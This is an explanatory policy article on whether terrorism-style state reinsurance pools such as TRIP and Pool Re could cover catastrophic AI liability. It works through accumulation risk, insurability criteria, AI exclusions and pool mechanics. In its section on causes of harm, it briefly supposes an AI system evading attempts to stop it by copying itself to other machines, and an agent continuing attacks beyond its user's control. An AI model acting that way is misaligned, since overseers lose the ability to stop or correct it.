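# Could state-backed reinsurance pools make catastrophic AI harms insurable?

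## Why insurers avoid catastrophic AI losses

A state-backed reinsurance pool is a body through which many insurers share one kind of loss, usually with a government guarantee above the pool's own funds. Insurers bear the smaller losses, and the state guarantees the largest. Several countries set up such pools, or similar guarantees, after terrorist attacks drove private insurers out of the market, as the attacks of September 11, 2001 did in the United States. Some policy analysts now want the same arrangement for catastrophic harm from artificial intelligence (AI), particularly the liability of companies that build and use it. Whether it would help depends on why insurers avoid these losses, because a government guarantee can make up for a shortage of capital but not for ignorance of the odds.

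### What a premium pays for

An insurer collects a yearly premium from many customers and pays the claims of the few who suffer a loss. The premium has to cover the expected loss, expenses such as commissions, inspections and lawyers, and the cost of capital. The expected loss is the chance of a loss times its size, so a 1% yearly chance of losing $1m costs $10,000 a year on average. The cost of capital arises because claims exceed premiums in a bad year. The insurer must hold money of its own to cover the shortfall, and the investors who provide it want a return for the risk of losing it. This cost is fairly small in car insurance, but it can be far larger than the expected loss when losses are rare and happen all together.

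Insurers also buy insurance for themselves, called reinsurance. An insurer that can absorb a $50m loss from one event might keep that much of the risk (its retention) and pay a reinsurer to cover the next $200m. The reinsurer covers insurers all over the world, so it might hold the risk of both hurricanes in Florida and earthquakes in Japan. Since the two seldom strike in the same year, it needs less capital for each dollar of cover than an insurer operating only in Florida would. Reinsurance spreads a loss across more companies but doesn't reduce the total.

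When a factory owner insures a building against fire, both the owner and the insurer know roughly what it would cost to rebuild. Liability insurance, by contrast, pays what the customer owes to other people, and only the policy limit caps the payout. The claim may arrive years after the harmful act, and its size depends on courts.

Courts have settled little about liability for AI. A claimant against an AI provider must typically prove actual harm, a breach of duty or contract, and a direct causal link between them, according to *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a report for the Geneva Association, the insurers' international body. Many software companies also limit their liability in their terms of service. Because it is difficult to see why an AI system acted as it did, many legal scholars think fault will be too hard to prove and favour strict liability, under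 which the seller pays whether or not it was at fault. The legal scholar Mark Geistfeld argues, in an abstract reprinted by LexBlog, that this reasoning skews the analysis towards strict liability. An insurer writing a policy today has to guess which rule will apply.

### Many policies, one cause

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1m loss. The expected loss is $100m a year (10,000 × 0.01 × $1m), whether or not the losses happen together. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation of the total is $1m × √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about $10m, and the insurer will pay between $80m and $120m in about 19 years out of 20. Now suppose that all 10,000 customers rely on the same AI model, and that the losses happen only when the model fails for everyone. The insurer then pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10bn in the other year. The standard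 deviation is $10bn × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about $1bn, which is 100 times as large as when the losses were independent.

The more an insurer's total losses can vary, the more it must charge. Suppose a regulator requires the insurer to hold enough money to survive all but the worst year in 200, and investors want 8% a year on the capital they put at risk. If losses are independent, the insurer needs about $26m of capital beyond the expected loss, which adds about $200 to each $10,000 premium. If they share the common cause, it needs $9.9bn, which adds about $79,000. Customers would then pay around $89,000 a year, before expenses, for a 1% chance of collecting $1m. Few would buy at that price, and an insurer that charged $10,200 instead would go bankrupt when the model failed.

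Real portfolios lie somewhere between these extremes, but even a small correlation can make total losses vary much more. If ρ is the correlation between any two of n policies, the variance of the total is multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. For 10,000 policies and a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation rises from $10m to $100m. An insurer would struggle to detect such a small correlation from a few quiet years of claims.

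Insurers use the term accumulation risk for the chance that one cause will produce claims on many policies at once. In *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026), Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND, an American research institute, describe several ways this could happen (summarised for the insurance trade by Hinton (2026) in *RAND Read The Filings*). An attacker may find a weakness that many AI systems share. A foundation model (a general model on which many companies build their products) may fail, causing all those products to fail too. A court ruling may also suddenly make a widespread practice grounds for suing hundreds of companies, which they call legal shock. Reinsurance helps much less with these risks than with storms, because a reinsurer can spread storm risk between Florida and Japan, but firms in both places may use the same AI model and suffer losses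 together.

*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the market's concentration in a few foundation models as a risk that no insurer has yet priced credibly. It likens this risk more to terrorism or a pandemic than to ordinary accidents.

### What insurance does to the customer's incentives

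Insurers also worry about how their customers behave. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the loss. Adverse selection is the tendency of the riskiest buyers to buy the most cover when the insurer can't tell them apart from the rest. If the insurer charges everyone an average price, careful firms find it too expensive and leave. The remaining customers are riskier on average, so the insurer has to raise the price.

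AI insurance already shows some sign of adverse selection. Jia and colleagues report a survey of 600 people who help decide on corporate insurance in six large markets. Companies that used generative AI most often, or that had already had a severe failure with it, showed the most interest in cover. This evidence is suggestive at best, because heavy users also have more to insure, and an insurer that can see how heavily a customer uses AI can charge for it. Problems arise when the insurer can't see other things that affect the risk, such as whether the customer tests the system's output or has loosened its filters since the policy began.

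The usual remedies are to leave part of each loss with the customer, to inspect, and to charge careless customers more. The last two require the insurer to judge how safe an AI system is, which is hard with a proprietary model that its developer keeps changing, and perhaps harder with an openly released one that anybody can modify. Jia and colleagues suggest writing audits, outside certification and incident reports into policy terms. These would help to the extent that auditors know what to look for.

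Even without insurance, liability only weakly deters a firm that could cause more harm than it could ever pay for, which is known as the judgment-proof problem. If a developer has $20bn in assets and some chance each year of causing $200bn of harm, a safety measure that lowers that chance by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $200m a year to the public. It is worth only $20m a year to the developer, because bankruptcy would wipe out the rest of the debt. If the measure costs $50m a year, the developer has no financial reason to buy it. The developer also has little reason to insure the part of the harm it would never pay for. A thin market for very large cover therefore doesn't prove that insurers refuse to sell it, since demand may be missing too.

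### Three causes of harm, and two uses of "catastrophic"

AI can cause a large loss in at least three ways, and they give an insurer different things to estimate.

Misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to help do harm, is the case closest to terrorism. According to EconoFact, the dangers experts warn of include large-scale financial fraud and AI help with cyber, biological and chemical weapons. How often misuse happens depends on how many people want to do harm, what they can already do without AI, and how well the developer's safeguards work.

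An AI system can malfunction and cause harm without anyone intending it, for example when people rely on faulty code or a wrong diagnosis it produced. Of the ways AI can cause harm, malfunction is closest to the ordinary business of product liability insurers, who have long dealt with defective goods.

A system may also act outside its operators' control, doing something neither the developer nor the user wanted and evading attempts to stop it, for instance by copying itself to other machines. Insurers have almost no experience with this. Romanosky and Robinson trace the AI incidents and lawsuits they studied to six root causes, none of which is loss of control. Hinton lists the six as model error, security vulnerabilities, information and copyright violations, violations of civil and personal rights, malicious fraud and deception, and misconduct by management.

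The three can overlap. A criminal might use an AI agent to attack one company, and the agent might go on to attack others after the criminal has lost track of it. Whether a policy pays could then depend on which of these events a court treats as the cause.

The word "catastrophic" also causes confusion. Insurers use it for losses in the hundreds of millions of dollars, which can ruin a single company but which the industry as a whole routinely pays. AI policy writers usually mean something far larger. The AI developer Anthropic, for example, warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its filing for a stock market listing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The claim that catastrophic AI losses are uninsurable is doubtful for a $500m loss and quite plausible for a $500bn one. It is irrelevant to human extinction, because there would be no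 survivors to compensate.

### Nine tests of insurability

Insurers have a standard checklist for deciding whether they can cover a new kind of risk, which comes from B. Berliner's 1982 book *Limits of Insurability of Risks*. Of its nine criteria, five are actuarial (about the statistics of the losses), two concern the market and two concern society. Jia and colleagues applied the checklist to generative AI in October 2025.

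| Criterion | What it requires | Assessment for generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses occur by chance, at a rate insurers can estimate | Hard to judge while users lack systematic ways to validate output |
| Maximum possible loss | Insurers can survive the worst case | Failures in health care, finance or widely used code could overwhelm them |
| Average loss | A typical claim is moderate | High, because of fines and damage to reputation |
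| Loss frequency | Claims are common enough for statistics | Little data now, but probably enough in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry | Insurers know nearly as much about the risk as the customer | Insurers struggle to verify the systems and how firms manage them |
| Adequate premium | The price covers losses and costs, and buyers can afford it | Uncertainty pushes the price up, which hurts small firms most |
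| Coverage limits | Buyers can get as much cover as they need | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | The cover fits society's values | Harmful or biased content may make some cover unacceptable |
| Legal permissibility | The law allows the cover and is clear enough to define it | Copyright, liability and AI law are all still changing |

In the summary of their report, Jia and colleagues name maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry as the worst problems. The Geneva Association (2026) kept all three when it reissued the summary in June 2026. CSIS cites the assessment but lists loss frequency, instead of average loss, as an outright failure. The error matters because Jia and colleagues are fairly unconcerned about frequency. They call their ratings subjective and invite insurers to challenge them.

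The ratings cover the risks that businesses run when they use generative AI, most of which are ordinary. Some of the ratings ought to change for catastrophic losses. Ordinary failures may soon be common enough to provide useful statistics, but an event that happens once in fifty years won't do so within anyone's career, and the technology will be very different by the time enough data exists.

An insurer can cap what it pays on any one policy by writing a limit, but a limit doesn't cap the number of policies that one event will hit. Catastrophic AI risk therefore fails the criterion of maximum possible loss largely because of the common-cause problem. Insurers respond by offering limits that are too low for the customers who most need cover. A government guarantee could help with both maximum loss and common causes, since a treasury can borrow after a disaster on a scale that no insurer can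 match, but it would not by itself reduce information asymmetry.

### The market in late 2026

American insurers take much of their policy wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. New optional ISO clauses that took effect in January 2026 let insurers exclude bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury caused by generative AI. ISO forms appear in more than 80% of American property and casualty policies, but Hinton notes that RAND has no data on how many insurers have adopted the new clauses.

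Other evidence suggests that many insurers want the option to exclude AI. According to CSIS, more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April, a figure CSIS takes from the technology news site The Information. Some exclusions are much broader than ISO's. The insurer Berkley filed one for its specialty lines that applies to almost any involvement with AI, including staff training and what executives tell investors about AI. But insurers don't have to use an approved exclusion when they renew policies, and these counts don't show how many will.

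Romanosky and Robinson read the filings that licensed insurers must make with state regulators and found that most insurers neither exclude AI losses nor expressly cover them, because their policies don't mention AI. They identified this group by elimination, so its exact size is uncertain. A customer with a silent policy may well be insured, since the policy covers harms such as bodily injury and doesn't exclude AI as a cause, but the customer may have to sue to get paid.

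Silent policies are also risky for insurers. An insurer that has issued them has collected no premium for AI risk, set aside no capital for it, and may not know which of its customers depend on the same model. If a large AI failure happened next month, insurers could have to pay for much of the damage under policies they wrote without considering such a failure.

Some insurers expressly cover AI losses, but on a small scale. The German reinsurer Munich Re covers companies against losses when a model underperforms, makes things up or is biased. AXA XL and Coalition have added AI clauses to existing policies. Start-ups such as Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sell separate AI policies, and Trout, who works for AIUC, describes the exclusions as a business opportunity for such firms. CSIS puts the highest limits on such products at $25m to $50m per customer.

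The claims data that these insurers are gathering has little to do with catastrophes. Of 249 lawsuits over generative AI that RAND examined, 150 concern intellectual property or the way developers trained their models. Of 713 public incidents, 599 involve misinformation and deepfakes. An insurer could learn to price both kinds of loss accurately and still not know what to charge for covering the harm from an engineered pathogen.

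### What the developers themselves can buy

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, have more insurance cover than their customers, but not much more relative to what they might owe. CSIS puts OpenAI's cover at roughly $300m, based on press reports.

In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5bn to authors whose books it had used in training. Semafor, drawing on the Financial Times, reported that October that part of the money would come from the company's own funds. Anthropic has since confirmed that insurance did not pay the whole sum, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The settlement was five times OpenAI's reported cover, even though it arose from a copyright case in which nobody was hurt and no system failed.

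Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company submits to the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public, on October 26, 2026. In it, Anthropic warns that its present insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI-related incidents, as Zeballos-Roig (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. The filing also warns that individual insurers, and even the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity or the expertise to cover the harm, as paraphrased in EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

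Lawyers write the risk section of such a filing partly to protect the company from shareholders who might later sue, so they have every reason to include remote possibilities. The section doesn't estimate the risks it lists, but the company knows what insurers have offered it, so its wording is still informative. A state-backed pool exists to solve problems like a lack of capacity, but more capital alone won't fix a lack of expertise.

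Sellers reports that Anthropic also discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover certain losses of other parties with no upper limit. According to CSIS, developers shift risk to their customers by capping their own liability in contracts. Uncapped indemnities return some of that risk to Anthropic, which has told investors it may not be able to insure it.

### The case that the fears are exaggerated

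In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, the American law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey (2026) predict that concerns about insuring AI liability will prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". Existing liability policies already cover much of this liability without mentioning AI. The market for explicit AI cover is still tiny, but so was cyber insurance at first, and that is now a $16.6bn business in the United States alone. Abraham and Sharkey also object to treating AI liability as a single category. Liability for bodily injury and property damage, for example, can be assessed separately from other kinds, and a problem with one kind needn't spread to the others.

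Jia and colleagues recount that the first cyber insurance policies, in the late 1990s, covered little and had very low limits, and that cover widened as insurers gained experience. CSIS estimates that the market took about 20 years to mature. The Institute for Law & AI attributes this partly to missing data. Companies mostly had no duty to report attacks and preferred to keep them quiet, so insurers couldn't tell how often attacks happened or what they cost. AI insurers face much the same gap, and the technology they cover is changing faster.

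The new exclusions are harder to reconcile with the argument. Abraham and Sharkey offer bodily injury and property damage as a manageable category, but the ISO clauses let insurers exclude exactly those losses. If most insurers adopt the clauses, the silent cover that the argument starts from will shrink. However, exclusions were also an early step in cyber insurance, where they helped create demand for separate policies. On the evidence so far, Abraham and Sharkey are probably right about ordinary AI losses, such as a wrong diagnosis or a defamatory answer, each with its own victim and claim. These losses resemble the 10,000 independent policies, which insurers are good at covering.

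The argument doesn't apply to a loss that hits thousands of policyholders at once, or to a single liability of $100 billion, equal to about six years of the whole American cyber insurance business. The predicted growth may make such a loss harder to bear, because every new AI policy adds to the number of customers who depend on the same few models, and so increases what insurers would owe if one of those models failed.

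## How terrorism reinsurance pools divide a loss

Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, American insurers treated terrorism much as many of them now treat AI. Their standard commercial policies covered damage from any cause they didn't exclude, and they didn't exclude terrorism. Insurers charged almost nothing for this cover and held no reserves against it. After the attacks, they began to exclude terrorism, and the few that still sold cover asked very high prices.

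### The withdrawal of 2001

The September 11 attacks cost insurers about $59bn in 2024 dollars, according to the US Treasury's Federal Insurance Office in its *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Reinsurers reimbursed about two-thirds of that. *A Successful (Yet Somewhat Untested) Case of Disaster Financing* (Michel-Kerjan and Kunreuther, 2018) recounts that many reinsurers then refused to protect insurers against another large attack. An insurer that kept covering terrorism would have had to bear the whole terrorism risk of a skyscraper with its own capital.

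Before the September 11 attacks, Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid $125,000 a year for $750m of terrorism cover. Afterwards, insurers offered it $150m of cover for $6.9m a year, about 275 times as much per dollar of cover. The airport accepted because it could not operate without cover. The new premium would match the expected loss if an attack costing the full $150m happened about once every 22 years. Insurers may well have thought such an attack was less likely than that, since much of the premium for a rare loss pays for capital.

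Other businesses went without terrorism cover, which held up building projects because many mortgage lenders required it. State laws generally required workers' compensation, the insurance that pays employees injured at work, to include terrorism. Insurers could therefore turn an employer away but could not exclude the risk.

### Why cover disappeared so fast

A truck bomb under the World Trade Center cost insurers $725m in 1993, but in 2001 they were still including terrorism in their policies at no visible charge. In *Terrorism Losses and All Perils Insurance*, Kunreuther and Pauly compare two explanations for why the supply of terrorism cover was so unstable.

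In the standard economic model, an insurer allows for the chance of a ruinous loss even from causes it can't name, and adds something to every premium to cover it. A large attack then raises a price that already included some allowance for such losses. In the behavioural model, the insurer ignores any event whose probability seems to be below a threshold. It sees that it has paid very little for unnamed causes over the past ten years or so, and doesn't investigate further. When an attack raises the perceived probability of terrorism above the threshold, the insurer has to price a risk it has never studied. The behavioural model fits the events of 2001 better, and Kunreuther and Pauly favour it, though they know of no study that tests what the two models imply about insurers' profits.

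Insurers also dislike ambiguity, meaning odds that they can't estimate precisely from the data. In a 1993 survey cited by Michel-Kerjan and Kunreuther, underwriters wanted 1.43 to 1.77 times as much to insure a factory against a severe earthquake when the probability and the loss were vague as when both were precise. A later experiment with flood and hurricane cover found a difference of about 30%, and insurers seemed to mind disagreement among experts more than a wide range that the experts agreed on. That is discouraging for insuring AI, because experts disagree a great deal about its risks.

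Still, a multiplier of 1.77 can't account for a 275-fold increase. Some of the rest must be due to how little insurers had charged before, and some to a shortage of capital, because the attacks had used up much of insurers' and reinsurers' money just when they learned how much one event could cost them.

With AI, some insurers have departed from this pattern by filing exclusions before any catastrophe. In the behavioural model, a large AI loss has already crossed the threshold for those insurers. Cover may therefore shrink gradually as policies come up for renewal, rather than disappear after a single catastrophe. Insurers that have not addressed AI in their policies are in roughly the same position as terrorism insurers just before the September 11 attacks.

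### London in 1992 and 1993

Insurers in other countries had already reacted the same way. Kunreuther and Pauly note that private insurers stopped covering terrorism in South Africa in 1976 and in Northern Ireland in 1977, both times after attacks.

In April 1992, the Irish Republican Army (IRA) bombed the Baltic Exchange in the City of London. Reinsurers then announced that they would exclude terrorism in Britain from the start of 1993, and property insurers said they would have to do the same. In December 1992, the government agreed to back a new pool, Pool Re. It was barely organised when the IRA set off a truck bomb in Bishopsgate, also in the City, in April 1993.

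The World Trade Center bomb of February 1993 had no such effect on American insurers, perhaps because it looked like a single event, whereas the IRA was waging a long campaign and would obviously strike again. If so, insurers respond to what they expect next as well as to the size of the last claim.

### TRIP charges nothing in advance

Congress created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program (TRIP) in 2002 through the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA). For most kinds of commercial property and liability insurance, insurers must offer terrorism cover on much the same terms as the rest of the policy. The Act doesn't set a price, and customers may decline the cover unless state law requires it. The covered lines include product liability and some cyber insurance, but not professional liability.

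In return, the federal government pays part of the insurers' losses from any attack the Treasury Secretary certifies as terrorism. Insurers pay no premium for this coverage. The terms for 2026 are as follows.

- An insurer's deductible is 20% of the premium it earned in the covered lines during the previous year.
- Above the deductible, the government pays 80% of the insurer's losses and the insurer pays 20%.
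- The government pays nothing until certified attacks have cost the whole industry $200m in the calendar year (the trigger).
- The government and the insurers together pay at most $100bn for one year's attacks.

Congress has made these terms less generous over time. The deductible rose from 1% in 2002 to 20% in 2007. The original Act had no trigger, but Congress added one in 2005 and set it at $50m for losses in 2006. The federal share fell from 85% to 80% between 2015 and 2020. The Federal Insurance Office has not seen these changes disrupt the market.

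### One claim, step by step

Suppose an insurer earned $1bn of premium in the covered lines last year, and a certified attack costs it $700m. Its deductible is $200m (20% of $1bn). The insurer also pays 20% of the remaining $500m ($100m), for a total of $300m, and the government pays the other 80% ($400m). If no other insurer had a claim, the industry's loss is $700m, well above the trigger.

The Treasury later recovers the $400m from policyholders. Each year it calculates an industry retention, which is the sum of all insurers' deductibles averaged over three years and is $58.7bn for 2026. If insurers bear less than the smaller of the retention and the total insured loss, the Treasury must collect the shortfall from policyholders, plus 40%. If R is the industry retention, L the total insured loss and U the amount insurers paid without reimbursement, the Treasury collects 1.4 × (min(R, L)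 − U), or nothing if that is negative.

In the example, min(R, L) is $700m and U is $300m, so the Treasury must collect 1.4 × $400m = $560m. Insurers collect this recoupment by adding a surcharge to every policy in the covered lines, including policies held by businesses that declined terrorism cover and policies sold by insurers that had no claims. Premiums in these lines came to $327bn in 2025, so collecting $560m in a single year would add about 0.17%. A business that pays $100,000 for its insurance would owe an extra $171.

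At this size of loss, the government ends up $160m ahead before interest, so it acts more like a lender than an insurer. The money goes to insurers that had claims, and other people repay it.

The think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) argues in its *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report* (2026), a comment to the Treasury, that recoupment works better than prepaid premiums in the first years of a cyber insurance scheme, because nobody can set such premiums accurately without claims data. This is a fair point about AI too. But under recoupment, the businesses creating the risk pay nothing in advance for the government's promise, and afterwards they share the bill with businesses that had no part in creating that risk.

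### The same loss can cost the government billions or nothing

The deductible applies to each insurer separately, so the federal payment depends on how a loss is spread across insurers. The table applies the 2026 terms to five hypothetical losses. In the concentrated cases, the affected insurers have $50bn of relevant premium between them. In the even cases, the loss is spread across the whole $327bn market in proportion to each insurer's premium.

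| Insured loss | Who is hit | Insurers pay | Government pays at first | Compulsory surcharges | Federal payments outside compulsory recoupment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.7bn | One insurer with $1bn of premium | $0.3bn | $0.4bn | $0.56bn | None |
| $50bn | Concentrated | $18bn | $32bn | $44.8bn | None |
| $50bn | Even | $50bn | Nothing | None | None |
| $100bn | Concentrated | $28bn | $72bn | $43.0bn | $41.3bn |
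| $100bn | Even | $72.3bn | $27.7bn | None | $27.7bn |

A $50bn loss spread evenly across insurers would bring no federal money under TRIP, because the industry's deductibles total about $65bn. That is reasonable for a bomb, since the losses tend to fall heavily on the insurers of one district. An AI model that failed for customers of every insurer at once would spread losses more evenly, so a scheme with TRIP's terms would give insurers little help until the loss was enormous. However, an evenly spread $50bn loss would cost each insurer about 15% of a year's premium, which most could probably survive.

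Taxpayers face a real risk of lasting cost only in the last two rows, and even there the Treasury Secretary can choose to recover the remaining money through further surcharges.

An insurer that has met its deductible owes nothing toward total insured losses above $100bn, and the Treasury decides what fraction of each claim gets paid. If an attack caused $200bn of insured losses, policyholders would receive about half of their insured losses, and Congress would have to decide whether to pay the rest.

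### Pool Re builds a fund

The British scheme, Pool Re, collects money before an attack. It is a mutual, owned by the insurers that use it. Membership is voluntary, but most insurers of commercial property in Britain belong. A member must offer terrorism cover to any commercial property customer who wants it, and then reinsures that risk with Pool Re for a premium. Customers can't insure only their most exposed buildings, a rule meant to limit adverse selection.

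After the British Treasury certifies an attack, Pool Re's member insurers with claims pay first, up to a retention based on their market share, and Pool Re pays the rest. Pool Re had a fund of roughly £7bn in the mid-2020s, built from premiums and investment returns, and it buys more than £2bn of reinsurance from private companies. If the fund and the reinsurance ran out, the Treasury would lend Pool Re whatever it needed to pay its claims, and Pool Re would repay the loan from later premiums. Since 2015 Pool Re has paid the Treasury about half its premium income for this guarantee.

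In April 2025 Pool Re also replaced its policy-by-policy arrangement with a yearly contract for each insurer's whole terrorism business, which gives members more freedom to set their own prices.

American insurers have also collected premiums for terrorism cover, about $64.1bn from 2003 to 2025 according to the Federal Insurance Office. That figure excludes captives, which are insurers owned by the businesses they insure. It is more than the industry retention for 2026, but TRIP has no fund to hold the money, so it has gone into reinsurance, expenses, dividends and the insurers' general capital. After an attack, the insurers that collected the most premiums might not be the ones with the claims.

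A fund takes decades to fill. Pool Re needed about thirty years to reach £7bn, which would cover only 7% of a £100bn loss. In its early years it relied on the Treasury's guarantee almost as heavily as TRIP relies on the US government's.

### France, Germany and Australia

Other governments combine the same elements differently. A 1986 French law required property insurers to cover terrorism, so French insurers could not simply exclude it when reinsurers withdrew after 2001. The German scheme is voluntary because insurers there could exclude terrorism. Australia lets insurers write exclusions but cancels them by law once the government declares an attack a terrorist incident.

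| | France | Germany | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme | GAREAT, a pool founded in 2002, for large property risks | Extremus, a specialist insurer founded in 2002, for large properties | Australian Reinsurance Pool Corporation, a public body founded in 2003 |
| Must insurers cover terrorism? | Yes, in property policies | No | In effect yes, after a declared incident |
| Who pays first | Members, then private reinsurers, for a total of between €2bn and €3bn | Extremus and its reinsurers, up to about €2.5bn | Insurers, then the pool's fund and private reinsurers |
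| State promise above that | Unlimited, through the state-owned reinsurer CCR | About €6.5bn | A$10bn |
| Use so far | Claims have stayed within the private layers | No call on the state | The government declared the 2014 Sydney café siege an incident, but insurers' own retentions absorbed the claims |

Britain and France promise to pay without limit, whereas the United States, Germany and Australia cap what the state will pay. An unlimited guarantee protects policyholders better but exposes taxpayers to a risk that nobody has measured. A cap makes the promise easier to price because the government knows the most it can lose.

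### Has TRIP kept cover available?

Terrorism cover is now cheap and common in the United States. The Federal Insurance Office reports that about 31% of insurers include it in ordinary policies at no extra charge, and that where insurers do charge, it makes up about 2.6% of the premium. Policies with terrorism cover account for about 78% of premiums in commercial multi-peril insurance, a package that small and medium-sized firms often buy.

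Larger firms buy terrorism cover less often. About 60% of the broker Marsh's clients had cover under TRIA in the decade to 2015, according to Michel-Kerjan and Kunreuther. Some of the other 40% had bought separate terrorism policies or insured themselves instead. Aon, another broker, told the Treasury that the price of terrorism cover for property has fallen by about 80% since TRIP began, and that the share of customers buying cover has risen by about 130%.

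These figures show that cover stayed available while TRIP existed, but they don't show that TRIP was the cause. The law requires insurers to offer the cover. Insurers also rebuilt their capital after 2001, and no attack of similar size followed, so prices would probably have fallen without TRIP. Most of the organisations that praised TRIP to the Treasury sell, arrange or buy insurance, and all of them benefit from federal backing that has no upfront charge.

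Insurers' behaviour when TRIA was close to expiring is better evidence. The Coalition to Insure Against Terrorism, which represents buyers, told the Treasury that when Congress left renewal until the last year, some insurers added "springing exclusions" to policies, which would end terrorism cover if TRIA expired. Those insurers evidently didn't want to hold the risk alone. Congress let TRIA lapse at the end of 2014 but renewed it in January 2015, so the lapse was too short to show whether private cover would have survived. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, still considers that uncertain.

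Workers' compensation provides another test of whether TRIP reassures insurers, because they can't exclude terrorism from that coverage. If the risk worried them, they would turn employers away, and more employers would end up in the residual market, where state rules make insurers share the employers that none of them would cover voluntarily. The residual market's share of premiums stayed between 4% and 6% from 2007 to 2024. That is consistent with TRIP reassuring insurers, but also with insurers no longer worrying about terrorism.

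Private companies carry more of the risk than they did at first. The industry retention rose from $48.5bn in 2024 to $58.7bn in 2026 only because premiums grew. Private reinsurers have returned, but their capacity for terrorism has grown more slowly than for natural disasters. One insurers' association warned the Treasury that much higher deductibles would make terrorism a threat to the survival of all but the largest insurers. Take-up of terrorism cover has fallen lately, particularly when measured by policy limits, and the Federal Insurance Office can't tell whether the fall is related to terrorism.

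Even with the federal promise, insurers may exclude nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks where state law allows it. TRIP has therefore done more to keep cover on sale for bombings and similar attacks than for the attacks that could kill the most people, which include some of the harms people fear most from the misuse of AI.

### No state guarantee has faced a catastrophe

The Treasury has never certified an attack under TRIA, and TRIP has never paid a claim. Insurers know the formula for reimbursement, but nobody has seen how long payment takes or how officials would divide $100bn among claims totalling more than that. Michel-Kerjan and Kunreuther call the programme a success but untested by a large loss, and they doubt anyone can predict how insurers and politicians would react to one.

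Recoupment may be the weakest part. After the concentrated $50bn loss in the table, the Treasury would have to collect surcharges equal to nearly 14% of a year's premiums, by the end of September 2029 if the attack happened in 2026. Businesses far from the attack would be paying while the economy was perhaps still recovering. They would surely ask Congress to cancel or delay the surcharges, and if Congress agreed, the loan would become a subsidy.

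Pool Re has paid a little over £600m in claims since 1993, most of it for three IRA bombs, in Bishopsgate in 1993 and in London's Docklands and Manchester in 1996. It has never needed the Treasury's money. Its record shows that a pool can collect premiums, pay claims and remain solvent after attacks that cost a few hundred million pounds, but a large private insurer could also have done this. None of the five governments has yet had to pay out on its guarantee.

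### TRIP's renewal

TRIP expires on December 31, 2027. Congress first authorised it for three years, to give private insurers time to recover, and has since renewed it four times.

A fifth renewal of TRIP is close. The House of Representatives passed its version of the bill in June 2026 by 373 votes to 15 (Recamara, 2026, *Senate committee clears TRIA extension as brokers flag market uncertainty*). The House bill would extend TRIP to 2034, set deadlines for the Treasury to decide whether to certify an attack and, from 2029, double the smallest loss it can certify to $10m (Congressional Record, 2026). The Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to reduce the federal deficit by more than $1bn, presumably because the Treasury recovers more than it pays out after most attacks.

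The Senate passed a different bill without opposition on September 28 (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). As introduced, the Senate bill only extended TRIP to 2034 and postponed the recoupment deadlines to match (U.S. Senate, 2026, *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2026*). House leaders scheduled a vote on the Senate bill for December 8 (Newsroom America, 2026, *House Returns Tuesday to Vote on Postal Facility Namings*). If the House passes it unchanged, it goes to the president. Neither the House bill nor the Senate bill as introduced changes the deductible, the federal share, the trigger or the cap.

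## Which AI events a terrorism-style pool would cover

TRIP and Pool Re pay only for attacks that their governments certify as terrorism. Neither government had AI in mind when it chose its definition. Both definitions depend on human attackers' motives, so they fit terrorist misuse of AI fairly well but exclude accidents, including the failure of a widely used model.

### The two definitions

The American definition of terrorism is in the U.S. Treasury's *Title I of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*, the current text of TRIA. Pool Re uses the definition in a British act of 1993. The 2025 reform of the scheme left that definition unchanged, according to Pool Re's *Note for Members on changes to Scheme Documents* (2024). In *Letter from HM Treasury to Pool Reinsurance Limited*, Nurse (2025) explained how the British Treasury interprets the 1993 act but warned that no court has ruled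 on it.

| Element | TRIA | Pool Re |
|---|---|---|
| Violence or damage | The act is violent, or dangerous to human life, property or infrastructure | The act itself need not be physical, but the cover is for commercial property and lost business |
| Attacker | One or more individuals | Someone acting for, or in connection with, an organisation |
| Intent | To coerce the American population, or to influence the US government by coercion | The organisation seeks to overthrow or influence any government by force or violence |
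| Place | Damage in the United States, or to certain aircraft, ships and diplomatic missions | Great Britain |
| Minimum loss | More than $5m in the covered kinds of insurance | None in the definition |
| Who decides | The Treasury Secretary, after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security | The British Treasury |

A lone attacker with political demands could meet the American definition in TRIA, which depends on the purpose of the attack. The British definition requires a connection to an organisation, and Nurse explains that merely sharing an organisation's aims would probably not be enough. This difference may matter more if AI lets one person do what used to take a group.

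The $5m minimum is easier to reach because the Treasury counts losses that customers bear themselves under deductibles or exclusions. But the government reimburses only what insurers pay. An attack could therefore count as terrorism and still bring no federal money if the relevant policies excluded the damage.

Certification can also hurt businesses that decline terrorism cover, because their policies usually exclude certified acts. As the Treasury noted in its 2021 rule on TRIP, that exclusion doesn't apply if the Secretary doesn't certify an attack. The insurer may then have to pay the claim without federal help. No court can review the Secretary's decision.

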